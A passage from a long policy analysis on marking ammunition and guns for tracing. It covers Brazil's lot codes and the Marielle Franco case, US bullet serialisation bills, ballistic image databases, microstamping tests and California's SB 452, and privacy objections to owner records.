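Design files weaken this defence because a skilled designer has to do the work only once, and anyone can then easily copy the file without meeting the designer. A printer's owner still needs other parts and some skill, so California's rules on barrels may matter more than its rules on files. The case for marking factory-made guns therefore depends on how much skill, time and hard-to-get material home production still requires. If printing a reliable gun became as easy as assembling a kit, a rule aimed at sellers would lose much of its effect on people who plan ahead, though it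 would still affect the many criminals who use whatever gun they can get.

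## Marks on batches of ammunition, and databases of fired cartridges

A home-built gun has no serial number, but it still needs cartridges, and most people buy factory-made ones. A cartridge is a metal case that holds a primer, gunpowder and a bullet. A semi-automatic pistol throws out the empty case after each shot, so police often recover cases even when they never find the gun.

Governments have tried to use fired cartridge cases in two ways. Brazil requires makers to stamp a code on some ammunition, and American legislators proposed a stricter rule. Maryland and New York instead kept images of the marks that each new handgun leaves on the cases it fires.

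### Cheap, numerous and used once

American factories made about 12 billion cartridges a year in the 2000s, according to NRA-ILA's *Why Microstamping and Bullet Serialization Won’t Work* (2008), an article by a firearms examiner. They made a little over three million guns a year, or more than 3,000 cartridges for every gun.

Cartridges are also cheap. A marking cost of ten cents would be negligible on a $400 pistol, but it would add 20 to 33 percent to the price of a round that sells for 30 to 50 cents. An owner can use a pistol for decades but can fire a cartridge only once.

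A mark on ordinary American ammunition, like one on gunpowder, would also have had no custody record linking it to a buyer. After 1968, buyers had to sign a register for each box of cartridges, but Congress dropped that requirement in 1986 for everything except armour-piercing ammunition.

### Lot size and the length of the list

Ammunition makers already print lot numbers on their packaging, but a production lot can run to millions of rounds. The size of the lot determines how much a code on the cartridge can tell the police:

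number of buyers = rounds in the lot ÷ rounds per buyer

If 200 people each buy a box of 50 rounds from a lot of 10,000, the lot's code leaves police with 200 leads. The table applies the same arithmetic to an output of 12 billion rounds a year.

| Rounds sharing a code | Codes needed each year | Buyers per code |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 12,000 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 million | 200 |
| 1,000 | 12 million | 20 |
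| 50 | 240 million | 1 |

Cutting the list of buyers to a tenth takes ten times as many codes, and changing codes costs money. According to a patent in the Canadian Patents Database, press-stamping a code into the case requires dies made for that batch, which the factory cannot reuse. If a set of dies cost $200 (an invented figure), it would add two cents a round to a lot of 10,000 and four dollars a round to a lot of 50.

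A list of 200 buyers can still be useful. If the cases at a scene come from two lots, police can look for someone who bought from both, and there may be only a few such buyers. This works only if shops record who bought which lot. The number of buyers also varies widely around the average. One customer may buy an entire lot, but that customer may be an institution with thousands of employees.

### Brazil and the murder of Marielle Franco

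Brazil adopted lot marking in its *Statute of Disarmament* (22 December 2003). Every box of ammunition sold in the country must carry a barcode that identifies the maker and the buyer. The police, the armed forces and certain other bodies may buy only cartridges with the lot and purchaser marked on the base. An order of 28 December 2004 set out the details, including a limit of 10,000 rounds per lot, according to Brazil's *Ammunition – Marking* (2008), part of a report to the UN.

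On 14 March 2018 gunmen in Rio de Janeiro killed Marielle Franco, a city councillor, and her driver, Anderson Gomes. Investigators found thirteen 9 mm cases from a lot coded UZZ-18. The Intercept's *Shell Shocked* (2019) reports that Companhia Brasileira de Cartuchos (CBC), Brazil's dominant ammunition maker, had sold this lot to the Federal Police in 2006. The lot contained 1.859 million rounds, about 186 times the 10,000-round limit.

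Investigators read the mark and a record linked it to a buyer, but the buyer was a national police force, which had distributed the rounds to units around the country, as Alves reported in the Rio Times. Rounds from the same lot had turned up in a massacre in greater São Paulo in August 2015 that killed at least 17 people, and in fights between drug gangs. Courts convicted three military police officers and a local officer of the massacre, but none of them belonged to the force that had bought the ammunition.

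Raul Jungmann, then minister for public security, said that thieves had diverted the rounds years earlier. According to a press digest from the Ministério Público Federal (2018), Brazil's federal prosecution service, he said that one theft had probably happened at a post office building in the state of Paraíba, which the postal service disputed. The Federal Police had by then opened more than 50 inquiries into the missing ammunition. *How Rio de Janeiro officials and police worked with militias* (Coutinho, 2024) reports that they did not arrest three men suspected of ordering Franco's murder until March 2024. The lot code could not have identified these men, because it could be traced only as far as the police force's purchase.

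If CBC had divided the order into 186 lots of 10,000 rounds, and the Federal Police had recorded which unit received each lot, the code could have led investigators to the office or shipment that lost the rounds. CBC told The Intercept that 10,000 was the limit for dividing up a batch, and that it had followed the quantities the army authorised. The armed forces said that the limit applied to any purchase. Either CBC broke the rule or the army, which was responsible for enforcing it, allowed the sale.

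The Navy bought an even larger lot in 2007, of more than 19 million rounds. In July 2018 journalists from The Intercept found cartridge cases from it after two gunfights in Rio, three miles apart. The Navy had taken part in neither and had no record of losing any of the ammunition. A limit on lot size would not have fixed this problem, because someone also has to notice that rounds are missing.

These two cartridge cases were among 137 that the journalists collected over 100 days in 27 neighbourhoods. They identified the lot for 52 of the 94 Brazilian cases but the buyer for only four, which they knew because prosecutors in Paraíba had investigated the same lots. CBC shares the key to the codes only with the army, and government agencies refused to release it. The results therefore show how little outsiders can learn from a code whose records are secret, but they are a poor measure of what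 police could do with the codes.

Forty-two of the 137 cases were foreign, and most of those could not have entered Brazil legally. Army data showed that the share of Brazilian cartridges stamped with identifying information fell from 43 to 26 percent between 2010 and 2018. Brazil therefore had a large supply of unmarked ammunition, and its marked lots were too big to be of much use.

### Ammunition at the UN

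Brazil reported its rule to the UN, but no UN agreement obliged it to mark cartridges. The International Tracing Instrument of 2005 covers only weapons. Governments disagreed about including ammunition, and the working group that negotiated the instrument recommended addressing ammunition in a separate UN process. The instrument relies on a unique mark for each weapon, which would have been hard to extend to cartridges, since factories make them by the billion.

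The separate process took until 2023, when the General Assembly adopted the Global Framework for Through-life Conventional Ammunition Management. The framework is a political commitment, not a treaty. It covers every stage from manufacture to disposal, and aims to prevent accidental explosions in depots and keep ammunition from reaching criminals and armed groups. It encourages marking and record-keeping, among other measures, but does not require a unit mark on every cartridge.

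### A code on every bullet

In the 2000s some American legislators proposed shrinking the lot to a single box, which the industry called bullet serialisation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Ammunition Accountability Act*, a bill from the 2007–2008 session, was typical. Makers would etch a code on the base of each bullet, and shops would record the code with the buyer's name, date of birth and identity card number. The state police would run a database, open only to law enforcement for criminal investigations. In the system behind the bills, all the cartridges in a box would share one code, which would also appear on the cartridge cases.

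California came closest to passing such a law. In 2005 its attorney general, Bill Lockyer, backed SB 357, a bill to mark all handgun ammunition, and the state Senate approved it by 21 votes to 18. The Assembly never voted on it. Legislators amended the bill to remove the marking provisions, according to a legislative history in the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Handgun Ammunition Vendor Licenses* (2009). In 2008 legislators introduced 31 such bills in 18 states, and none got out of committee, according to Henig's *Ammunition Accountability Act* (2009), an article for FactCheck.org.

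Much of the 2008 campaign came from a company that stood to profit from it. Russ Ford, Steve Mace and John Knickerbocker spent four and a half years and about $200,000 on a patent for coding ammunition. Seattle Weekly's *Three Seattle Guys Want to Bar-Code Bullets* reports that no manufacturer wanted the system, so the company hired a lobbyist, who set up a website called Ammunition Accountability and promoted bills that would make coding compulsory. Alan Gottlieb, a gun-rights campaigner, objected that such a law would give the company a monopoly. Ford replied that patents exist to let inventors recover their costs. That is a fair defence of patents, but it doesn't explain why a legislature should make every ammunition maker buy from one inventor.

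### What would it have cost?

Estimates of the cost of marking bullets were more than a thousand times apart. A laser manufacturer that studied the question for the patent holders put it at 0.14 cents a bullet, including new equipment and materials. The sponsors of California's bill said half a cent. *Serial Killers*, an article in the shooting magazine *Handguns*, gives the industry's estimate that the price of a round could rise from 30 to 50 cents to between $2 and $3.

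NRA-ILA's *Lockyer, Dunn and Perata Misrepresent Their Bullet Registration Scheme* (2005) sets out the industry's reasoning. SAAMI, the body that sets technical standards for American ammunition, expected a day's production to take three weeks, because makers would have to engrave every round and work in lots of 20, 50 or 100 instead of millions. Factories would also have to keep each coded bullet with its matching case and box, even though inspectors constantly pull cartridges off the line for testing.

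Sorting the cartridges is a more serious problem than engraving them, and the low estimates may have missed much of its cost. But the industry's own figures do not easily add up to several dollars a round. NSSF's *Bullet Serialization* puts the investment in new factories at hundreds of millions of dollars. Even $900 million, spread over ten years' output of 12 billion rounds a year, comes to

$900 million ÷ 120 billion ≈ 0.75 cents a round

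Interest, labour and record-keeping would add to that, and a law in one state would spread the cost over far fewer rounds. But the cost would reach several dollars only if production stayed extremely slow even after the investment. No large manufacturer had tried the process, so neither side could test its figure.

### Why the bills failed

Besides the cost, people objected that several bills would have restricted ammunition they already owned. South Carolina General Assembly's *Handgun and Assault Ammunition Coding* (2008) would have required private owners and shops to dispose of all uncoded rounds by January 2012. Cartridges can work for a century, so without such a clause the unmarked supply would have lasted for decades, but the clause would have affected every gun owner with uncoded rounds at home. A milder Illinois proposal would have let owners keep old rounds but restricted whom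 they could pass them to.

Gun owners were well organised against the bills. NRA-ILA's *Three Bullet Serialization (Registration) Bills Defeated in Hawaii!* (2008) credits calls and emails with defeating three bills in one week. At a hearing in Maryland, 35 people signed up to testify against the state's proposal. Opponents described the database as a back door to gun registration, since someone who regularly buys 9 mm cartridges presumably owns a 9 mm gun.

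Police support, which might have offset some of this opposition, was weak. NSSF lists the California Police Chiefs' Association and the union for Los Angeles police officers among the opponents of SB 357. Some feared higher prices for training ammunition. The head of Seattle's police union expected a black market in stolen bullets, although he said he would support coding if someone showed that it helped solve crimes.

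Opponents also said criminals could evade the mark by stealing marked ammunition, loading their own, or using a revolver, which keeps its empty cases until the shooter removes them. As with ghost guns, these methods would mainly have helped people who plan ahead. A more troubling possibility was that a shooter could collect used cases at a firing range and drop them at the scene, which would send police to an innocent buyer.

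The National Research Council's 2008 report *Ballistic Imaging* (Cork, Rolph and colleagues, 2008) considered engraved codes on guns and ammunition promising, but called for studies of durability, tampering and cost before anyone put them into practice. It also criticised the attempt to legislate based on the claims of "one or two vendors".

California then considered a bill that would have recorded buyers without marking the ammunition. In 2009 its Assembly voted 42 to 31 to license sellers of handgun ammunition and make them keep buyers' details for five years. The police chiefs of Los Angeles and several other cities supported the bill. Police could have used the records to find people who had bought cartridges despite being barred from owning a gun, but not to link a fired cartridge case to its buyer.

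### A library of fired cases

A gun leaves marks on the cartridges it fires, even if neither the gunmaker nor the ammunition maker adds any. The firing pin dents the primer, and the explosion presses the case against the breech face, the metal surface behind it, leaving an impression of that surface's tiny machining marks. Examiners have long compared these marks under a microscope to decide whether two cases were fired in the same gun.

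Maryland in 2000 and New York in 2001 began collecting such marks from every new handgun sold there, according to the National Academies' *Ballistic Imaging*. The maker fired each gun and packed an empty case with it in a sealed container. After the sale, a state laboratory photographed the case and stored the image. If police later found a case at a crime scene, a computer could rank the stored images by similarity, and an examiner would compare the most promising ones by eye. A match would lead police to the shop that sold the gun, even if they never recovered the weapon. New York kept buyers' names out of the image database, so investigators would have had to consult the sales records.

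The results were poor. By 2005 Maryland's database had contributed to one conviction, so NRA-ILA's 2008 article was slightly wrong to claim that neither Maryland nor New York had obtained any. Maryland ended its programme in 2015. New York spent $30 million over 11 years before ending the funding, according to CAT Outdoors' *A Sharpening Stone Defeats the Tech California Wants on Every New Pistol*, a gun blog's account of a 2026 letter from the federal standards agency NIST. Beretta estimated that test-firing for Maryland cost it about $7 a gun.

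Some of the databases' problems were administrative. *Feasibility of a National Reference Ballistic Image Database*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2008 study, reports that police rarely searched the databases, partly because they had to carry the evidence to a special site. The sealed containers supplied with new guns also did not always hold the right cartridge cases. When the police department in Scottsdale, Arizona, checked 15 new Glock pistols, both cases matched the gun for only two of them, and neither case matched for 11. The custody record had failed at the factory, before the guns were sold.

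### The 2008 advice

The National Research Council's committee considered whether to build a national version and concluded that it was "not advisable at this time", because it would be difficult to find the right gun among so many similar ones. Computing power was not the obstacle, and the committee estimated that 84 operators working in shifts could enter a million handguns a year.

Suppose a database holds 100,000 images, one of which comes from the gun used in the crime. For the most distinctive marks in the committee's tests, one way of analysing the data gave a 0.002 chance that any particular wrong image would score higher than the right one. On average, then,

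100,000 × 0.002 = 200

wrong images would rank above it. To have a 90 percent chance of finding the right image in the top ten, the error rate would have to be about thirty times lower. More favourable ways of grouping the same data raised the chance of success to between 50 and 90 percent, but most other marks did much worse. Searching only guns of the right calibre and type would help, perhaps cutting the set to a twentieth. At a million new handguns a year, even that smaller set would reach 100,000 in two years.

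Differences in ammunition made matching even more difficult, because harder metals take shallower marks and a criminal need not use the brand that the factory used for its test. NRA-ILA cites a California government study with a miss rate of 38 percent when all the cartridges came from one maker and 62 percent when the makers differed. California had already decided in 2001 that its own database was not feasible.

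The committee also pointed to the huge stock of existing guns that would never enter the database, and to revolvers, which leave no case behind unless the shooter empties the gun. The gun police traced most often in Maryland was a Smith & Wesson .38 revolver.

The committee was more favourable to NIBIN, ATF's existing network of images from crime scenes and from guns linked to crimes. NIBIN uses the same equipment, but every image in it is connected to an investigation, so a match can link two shootings. In a database of new guns, nearly all the images come from guns that nobody will ever use in a crime. The committee recommended improving NIBIN and keeping the state databases to test better matching methods.

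It also saw an advantage in engraving a known code on a gun part or cartridge instead of relying on accidental scratches. An investigator could read the code at the scene with a magnifying glass, without searching through thousands of similar images.

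## Marks left by firing: microstamping

A maker can also engrave a gun once so that it marks every cartridge it fires. Todd Lizotte and Orest Ohar, two American engineers, developed this method, microstamping, in the 1990s. According to the advocacy site Smoking Gun, they were engraving firing pins with logos at the time so that gunmakers could brand spent cases. Three states have since passed microstamping laws, including California, which has had one in some form since 2007. Gunmakers stopped introducing new pistol models there for ten years rather than comply, so no pistol on sale in the state has ever had to carry a microstamp.

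### How the code reaches the case

When a gun fires, characters engraved on the tip of its firing pin leave a mirror image in the dent that the pin makes in the primer. An investigator who finds the cartridge case can read the characters under a microscope. A database links them to the gun's make, model and serial number, so police can trace the gun without having the gun itself.

The impression is often imperfect because the pin can strike twice or drag across the primer, and gunpowder residue can fill the engraving. The inventors therefore added a backup called the gear code, a pattern around the edge of the pin that software can translate into the same characters.

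Part of a code can also be enough. Suppose a code has eight characters, each chosen at random from 30 symbols, and an examiner can read only four. The chance that another gun's code has the same four characters in the same places is

1 ÷ 30⁴ = 1 ÷ 810,000

In a database of a million pistols, about one other gun would share the first four characters of a pistol's code, provided makers assign the codes at random. If they number pistols in sequence, thousands of guns could share those characters.

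### What the tests found

The fullest test is a 2012 study by Scott Chumbley and colleagues, published in the journal of the American firearms examiners' association with funding from the US Department of Justice. They fitted engraved firing pins to three 9 mm pistols, a Sig Sauer, a Taurus and a cheaper Hi-Point, and fired 1,000 rounds from each, split evenly among ten brands of ammunition. For nine of the brands, both examiners could read all six characters on only 73.7 percent of the cartridge cases from the Hi-Point, compared with 98.1 and 94.2 percent from the other two pistols. The gear code was less dependable, and transferred very poorly or not at all to cases from the Taurus.

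Lizotte and Ohar were among the study's seven authors. The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Microstamping Viability Report* (2024) acknowledges that this raises a question of bias, but replies that the other five authors were independent and that the journal had the study reviewed. This reply addresses the suspicion of invented results better than doubts about the study's design. The study tested three pistols, which cannot represent the hundreds of models on sale, and the difference between the Sig Sauer and the Hi-Point shows how much the model matters.

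Earlier results were mixed. George Krivosta, an examiner at a crime laboratory on Long Island, recovered a full eight-character code from only 54 percent of the cartridge cases he tested in 2006. In 2008 David Howitt and two colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reported that characters on police training pistols were still legible after about 2,500 rounds, but that the codes around the edge of the pins had worn badly. They advised against a mandate until someone had tested more guns, but California had already passed its law in 2007.

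New Jersey ran its own test in August 2023. It asked anyone with an engraved gun to provide it, and only Lizotte's company responded, with a .45 Colt pistol. According to the company, the pistol had already fired more than 1,800 rounds. A state armourer fired it until the examiners had collected 50 cases, and they inspected ten of them.

| Cases examined | Characters legible, out of 8 | Share of gear code transferred |
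|---|---|---|
| First shot | 8 | 100% |
| Five chosen at random from ordinary firing | 7, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 100% on four, 50% on one |
| Three chosen at random from rapid fire | 4, 4, 4 | 100% on all three |
| Last shot | 7 | 80% |

Across the ten cases, the examiners read 56 of 80 characters, or 70 percent. Nine of the ten character codes were incomplete, which opponents have called a 90 percent failure rate. But eight of the ten cases carried the whole gear code, which is supposed to contain the same information. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. The examiners judged the gear code by eye and did not have the software that turns it into characters, so they did not confirm at the time that those eight marks would have led to the right gun.

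The three rapid-fire cases are the most relevant to a real shooting, where police often find several cases. If failures were independent, two cases at the Hi-Point's 73.7 percent would give a 93 percent chance of at least one full code. The New Jersey failures do not look independent, because the three cases mostly lacked the same characters, and combining them yields only five of the eight. Whatever spoils one impression, such as a hard primer or a dragging pin, probably spoils the next one too.

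The sample was also small. With eight successes in ten cases from one pistol, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 97 percent. The examiners also knew the code in advance, which makes a faint character easier to recognise. The test was adequate for New Jersey's question, which was whether a technology exists that can mark cases regularly, but it does not show how often a detective would get a wrong code.

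### California's first mandate

California's 2007 law required new models of semi-automatic pistol to stamp a code in two places on each cartridge case. The requirement could take effect only after the state certified that no patent restricted the technology, which it did in May 2013. From then on, makers had to include microstamping in any semi-automatic pistol they wanted to add to the state's roster of handguns approved for sale.

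Makers stopped submitting them. In a federal lawsuit against the rule, the chief executives of Smith & Wesson and Ruger declared that they could not comply. Smith & Wesson's chief executive said the law "requires the technology to perform at a level that it cannot", according to *Federal Review Finds Microstamping Technology Isn't Reliable*, an article on the gun-enthusiast site Pew Pew Tactical.

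Gun makers could refuse to adopt microstamping and keep their existing business because, as a notice from the California Department of Justice explained, pistols already on the roster could stay there without it. A company could go on selling its older models in California and its newer ones in other states. The roster shrank as makers dropped old models without adding new ones. NSSF counts 953 pistols in 2013 and 497 in November 2020, a fall of 48 percent. Microstamping was probably the main cause, but the state also required two other safety features that many new pistols lacked.

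In 2018 the California Supreme Court rejected NSSF's argument that the statute was invalid because compliance was impossible, and a federal appeals court upheld the requirement by two votes to one. But in 2022 the US Supreme Court told judges to test gun laws against historical tradition. In March 2023 a federal judge, Cormac Carney, applied that test in *Boland v. Bonta* and blocked all three of the roster's requirements for new pistols, including microstamping. He objected that Californians had to settle for decade-old models. While it appealed, the state asked the appeals court to restore the other two requirements but not microstamping.

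The reasoning here is somewhat circular. The makers' refusal to build microstamping pistols left Californians with old models, and the lack of newer ones then became a reason to strike the rule down. But if the makers were right that they could not meet the rule, the fault lay with the law. The evidence doesn't settle whether they could. Chumbley and New Jersey tested engraved firing pins, but the 2007 law required a mark in two places, and good results from a pin are no evidence that a second mark elsewhere on the case would have worked.

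### The 2023 reset

In September 2023 California replaced the requirement with SB 452, which mandates only one mark and takes effect in stages. The California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping* lists the steps the department must complete before dealers have any new duty.

| Deadline | What the law requires | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2025 | Investigate whether microstamping is technologically viable | Department found it viable on 18 July 2025 |
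| 1 September 2025 | Publish performance standards | Now in state regulations |
| 1 January 2026 | Begin accepting licence applications from makers of engraved parts | Procedure in place |
| 1 July 2026 | Fund at least one licensed maker, by grant or contract | No announcement by early August |
| 1 July 2027 | Decide whether parts or pistols are available | Pending |
| 1 January 2028 | Dealers may sell only certified microstamping pistols, if both findings are positive | Conditional |

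It is unclear whether the step due in July 2026 was taken. *California Microstamping Deadline Quietly Passes* (Edwards, 2026), an article on the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, reports that a Second Amendment lawyer found the lack of an announcement odd, because the attorney general usually publicises his gun policies. The money may go only to a maker that already holds a licence, and a licence requires samples that have passed tests at a certified laboratory. The simplest explanation is that no maker yet held a licence, although the department may have awarded the money without announcing it. Edwards points out that the law sets no penalty for missing the date and does not say that a delay would postpone the 2028 start.

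The legislature plainly learned from the first attempt. Under the old law only a gunmaker could put a compliant pistol on the roster, so gunmakers could stop the programme by doing nothing. Under the new one a gunsmith or dealer may install an engraved pin made by someone else and certify the pistol. According to the statute as published by FindLaw, the department must decide in 2027 whether engraved parts are available at commercially reasonable prices or microstamping pistols are readily available to buy. The first condition can be met even if every gunmaker refuses to take part.

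Refusing to adopt microstamping would also cost makers more under the new rule. The 2007 law exempted models already on the roster, but the new rule applies to every semi-automatic pistol that a maker produces or delivers to a dealer from January 2028, including older designs. Pistols already in a shop are exempt. A large maker would have to fit the pin, leave the fitting to dealers, or stop selling new semi-automatic pistols in California.

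New Jersey's 2022 law is less strict. Once the state has certified the technology and compliant pistols are on sale, each dealer must stock at least one microstamping model, and buyers get 10 percent off, up to $30. Buyers can still choose an ordinary pistol, which makes the law easier to defend, but so can anyone who plans to misuse a gun. The state certified the technology in February 2024, but a maker still has to submit a pistol for the roster.

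### What the federal standards agency said

On 12 August 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, sent Congress a seven-page letter on microstamping. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, had requested it in February. Opponents of microstamping have produced most of the publicity about the letter, and their summaries make stronger claims than the passages they quote. Pew Pew Tactical says NIST concluded that microstamping does not produce repeatable, legible codes, but it quotes a sentence in which NIST finds "significant disagreement regarding the viability of this technology". *NSSF* (Knighton, 2026), a column on Bearing Arms, quotes the agency as telling Babin that it "has not conducted independent research in this area". The letter reviews existing studies, mostly the same ones that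 California and New Jersey relied on.

No one has run a large, independent blind test of microstamping, in which examiners read codes they do not already know. CAT Outdoors reports that existing studies used few examiners and firing pins from a single maker, so NIST could not estimate an error rate for real conditions. Some codes stayed legible for as many as 2,500 rounds, but legibility varied with gun model, pin shape and ammunition. Lacquered cases took the mark less well, as did rimfire cartridges, which the pin strikes on the rim.

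This contradicts the two states less directly than the headlines suggest, and the letter notes that both found the technology viable. An engraved pin can mark a case, and for some pistols it does so most of the time. NIST thinks nobody has established whether it does so across the range of pistols on sale, after years of wear and with whatever ammunition a criminal has bought. California's legislature wrote "technologically viable" into the law without asking for an error rate, so a finding of viability was fairly easy to reach and supports less than the word implies.

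The letter's strongest objection to microstamping, quoted at length in NRA-ILA's *Commerce Dept. Explains Why Unconstitutional Microstamping is Also Ineffective* (2026), is that the code is easy to remove. A sharpening stone, a hammer or a small file will take it off, and the pistol still works. Firing pins are also replaceable, and owners sometimes change them as ordinary maintenance, so anyone can fit an unmarked one. The agency knew of no realistic way to prevent this.

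NIST reported two estimates of how much microstamping would add to the cost of a gun. Lizotte, the inventor, puts it at $3 to $10 in high-volume production, and industry representatives put it at more than $200. On a $400 pistol, that is an increase of at most 2.5 percent or more than 50 percent. The estimates may differ because they assume different production volumes. Suppose retooling a factory cost $10 million (an invented figure). Spread over three million pistols, that is about $3 each, but over 50,000 pistols it is $200. The cost under a national rule would therefore be closer to Lizotte's estimate. Under a rule in one state, it would be closer to the industry's, unless other companies made the pins and gunsmiths fitted them, as SB 452 allows. NIST added that nobody has estimated the cost of the national database that would connect codes to guns.

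### What supporters reply

The Coalition to Stop Gun Violence, which supports microstamping, says the inventors developed coatings that resist tampering and extra marks that remain legible after someone removes the characters on the firing pin's tip. Neither helps if the owner replaces the whole pin. SB 452 addresses this through criminal law, and its text on LegiScan's *Bill Text* prohibits anyone from modifying a pistol or its engraved part with intent to stop it marking cases. Intent will be hard to prove against a person who says the old pin had worn out.

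ATF's trace figures suggest that most people who misuse guns leave the serial number alone, and they would probably leave a microstamp alone too. But the straw purchasers and traffickers whom a trace can expose have the most to gain from replacing the firing pin. Smoking Gun argues that microstamping would deter them, because every cartridge case left at a shooting could lead back to the sale. It might, but a trafficker who handles ten pistols could also replace all ten pins in an evening.

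NIST's other objection was that criminals seldom buy guns from shops, so a trace may not lead to the shooter. That limitation applies to all gun tracing. Supporters can reasonably answer that police still find traces worth requesting, and that microstamping would let them trace guns they never recover. Matching codes on cartridge cases from two shootings would also show that the same pistol had fired them.

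Nobody knows how useful microstamping would be. Everytown (2025) told a Massachusetts commission that it could dramatically increase the number of gun crimes police solve. No state has yet required it on guns in actual use, so there are no solved cases to count. If a mandate starts, the first useful results might come fairly quickly. Police often recover pistols within a few years of their sale, so marked guns would begin to appear at crime scenes soon after 2028, alongside unmarked ones.

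### Can makers veto a mandate by refusing?

California's microstamping law was in force for ten years and survived two challenges, but not one cartridge case was marked with a code as a result. Gun makers could avoid marking without breaking the law or coordinating with each other, because any maker that went first would have borne the cost alone and undermined the industry's case that compliance was impossible.

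But other marking mandates lacked this weakness. The 1968 Gun Control Act covers every gun that a licensed factory makes for sale anywhere in the country, so a company that refused to add serial numbers would have had to leave the business. The treaty on plastic explosives prohibits making them unmarked. California's 2013 mandate, by contrast, applied only to new models sold in that state. A manufacturer's power to block a mandate seems to depend on what it can still sell if it refuses to comply.

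SB 452 takes most of that power from gunmakers but gives some of it to potential makers of engraved pins, because the programme now needs one of them to seek a licence. In New Jersey the only company to come forward belonged to the inventor. The patents are in the public domain, so others could enter, but few will invest in parts that nobody has to buy until 2028, under a rule that may not take effect. California's grants are meant to pay for supply before there is demand, so the missed or unannounced step of July 2026 is more serious than an ordinary delay.

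The department makes the other decisions, which include judging the technology, setting the standards and determining whether parts are available. The current attorney general supports the policy, but a successor who opposed it could decide the other way on the same facts. The statute requires the department to update its decision every year, so a refusal in 2027 would not necessarily be final.

Unlike an immediate mandate, triggers of this kind let buyers keep access to ordinary products while a technology is still immature. They also make someone responsible for finding out whether the technology is ready. When the National Research Council set conditions for taggants in 1998, no agency had a duty to test whether they had been met, and for years there was little progress. SB 452 assigns this work and sets deadlines for it, but agencies have missed such deadlines. New Jersey finished its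 investigation late, and Bearing Arms (2023) reported that New York had missed its own deadline. If missing a deadline has no consequence, the agency can decide how long to delay the mandate.

The condition that triggers a mandate matters as much as its timetable. California's two findings cover whether a pin can mark a case and whether people can buy the pins. Neither covers how often examiners misread a code or how many owners would remove it, though the system's value depends on both. A law could have required a blind test with many pistols and examiners before going ahead. The test would have cost money and taken perhaps a year or two, compared with the nineteen years since the first law.

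California has meanwhile passed another mandate that takes effect only once a condition is met. Morales (2026), in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*, reports that the state will require new 3D printers to include software that blocks the printing of gun parts, but only after ASTM, an industry standards body, publishes a standard that does not yet exist. Printers already in use are exempt. This time the condition depends on a private committee, and if its members never agree on a standard, the mandate never starts.

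## The objections from privacy and constitutional rights

Microstamps, taggants and coded bullets all depend on records of who bought what, and many gun owners object to those records as well as to the marks. Their argument has four steps:

1. An identification mark is useless without records.
2. The government can combine the records into a list of owners.
3. It can abuse the list, for instance to confiscate guns.
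4. Legislators should therefore refuse the mark.

### From a mark to a list

The objection's first step, that marking requires records, is correct for any mark meant to lead to a person. Jim Pasco, a former assistant director of ATF, was quoted in a 2013 Las Vegas Sun opinion article as saying that the NRA "objected to record-keeping" for taggants. NRA-ILA's 1999 account of a taggant trace included compulsory distribution records from the maker to the original buyer. But a detection mark needs no records, and a mark that identifies only the maker needs very few, though it is much less useful to a detective. Christopher Ronay, whose trade association opposed identification taggants, said in the same article that he did not see why tracing a product to its manufacturer would bother anyone.

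The second step is a prediction about what officials will do with scattered records. ATF keeps its archive from closed businesses unsearchable by name, but ordinary software can now read names from scanned forms, so the main barrier is legal. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that two of the four ATF data systems it examined had not always complied with a legal ban on consolidating dealers' records.

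People who fear abuse usually worry about confiscation, and Congress has shared that worry. When it let the president requisition property for defence in 1941, it barred him from using that power to make people register guns kept for sport or self-defence. *Congress Interprets the Second Amendment* (Halbrook, 2024), a history by a gun-rights lawyer, treats that law and the 1986 ban on a gun registry as declarations by Congress that the right to arms belongs to individuals.

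The United States has one federal gun register, and its history is some evidence against the fear that registration leads to confiscation. Giffords' *Federal Law on Registration of Firearms* explains that owners of machine guns, silencers and short-barrelled rifles and shotguns have had to register them under a 1934 law. When Congress banned new machine guns for private owners in 1986, it let people keep those already in lawful circulation, although the register would have shown officials where to find them. But these weapons are rare, and Congress could have chosen to confiscate them.

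The register now faces legal challenges unrelated to privacy. Congress had justified the register as a way to enforce a tax, but in 2025 it removed the tax on silencers and short-barrelled guns. In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas ruled that the government could no longer enforce key parts of the law against the plaintiffs, according to *Working Families Tax Cuts Delivers a Massive Win for the Second Amendment* (Smith, 2026), a statement by the congressman who wrote the repeal. The Kansas Attorney General announced that an injunction on the same ground protects gun owners in that state.

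Leaks of gun owners' data are a more ordinary danger than confiscation, and better documented. In June 2022 the California Department of Justice accidentally published the names and addresses of about 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry concealed guns. A burglar looking for guns could have used the file.

The conclusion that legislators should reject mandatory marking follows only if no law can allow tracing while preventing a registry. Congress has tried to write such a law since 1986. Opponents' best reply is that a later Congress can repeal the limits, while the serial numbers and sales forms will still exist. That is true, so the dispute is largely about how long legal limits last. The ban on a registry has lasted forty years, under presidents of both parties.

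### Keeping the trace and blocking the list

The Firearms Owners' Protection Act of 1986 limits the rules that ATF may write. Under the U.S. Code's *Section 926*, no new rule may require dealers' records to be recorded at or transferred to a government facility, or set up any system for registering guns, owners or sales. The same section preserves the government's power to trace a gun during a criminal investigation.

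Congress added further limits through ATF's annual budget, the best known being the Tiahrt amendments, named after Representative Todd Tiahrt. Starting in fiscal year 2003, they barred ATF from releasing trace data or reports of multiple handgun sales except to support a criminal investigation or a licensing proceeding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control*. Giffords' *Federal Law on Tiahrt Amendments* adds that they also require the FBI to destroy its records of approved buyers within 24 hours and bar ATF from requiring dealers to submit their inventories. Most of ATF's gun-related budget limits contain wording that seems intended to make them permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF)*.

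Supporters of the Tiahrt Amendments say that keeping trace data secret protects investigations. NRA-ILA argues that a trafficker could search published traces for the names of his straw purchasers and work out which officers, informants and witnesses were involved in a case against him. Gun Owners of America predicts in *ATF's Repeated Violations of the Tiahrt Amendments Cannot Go Unpunished* that campaigners would use the data to sue busy gun shops, on the theory that many traces imply misconduct. NSSF's *Firearms Tracing* quotes ATF's own warning that a trace alone does not show that a dealer or buyer broke the law.

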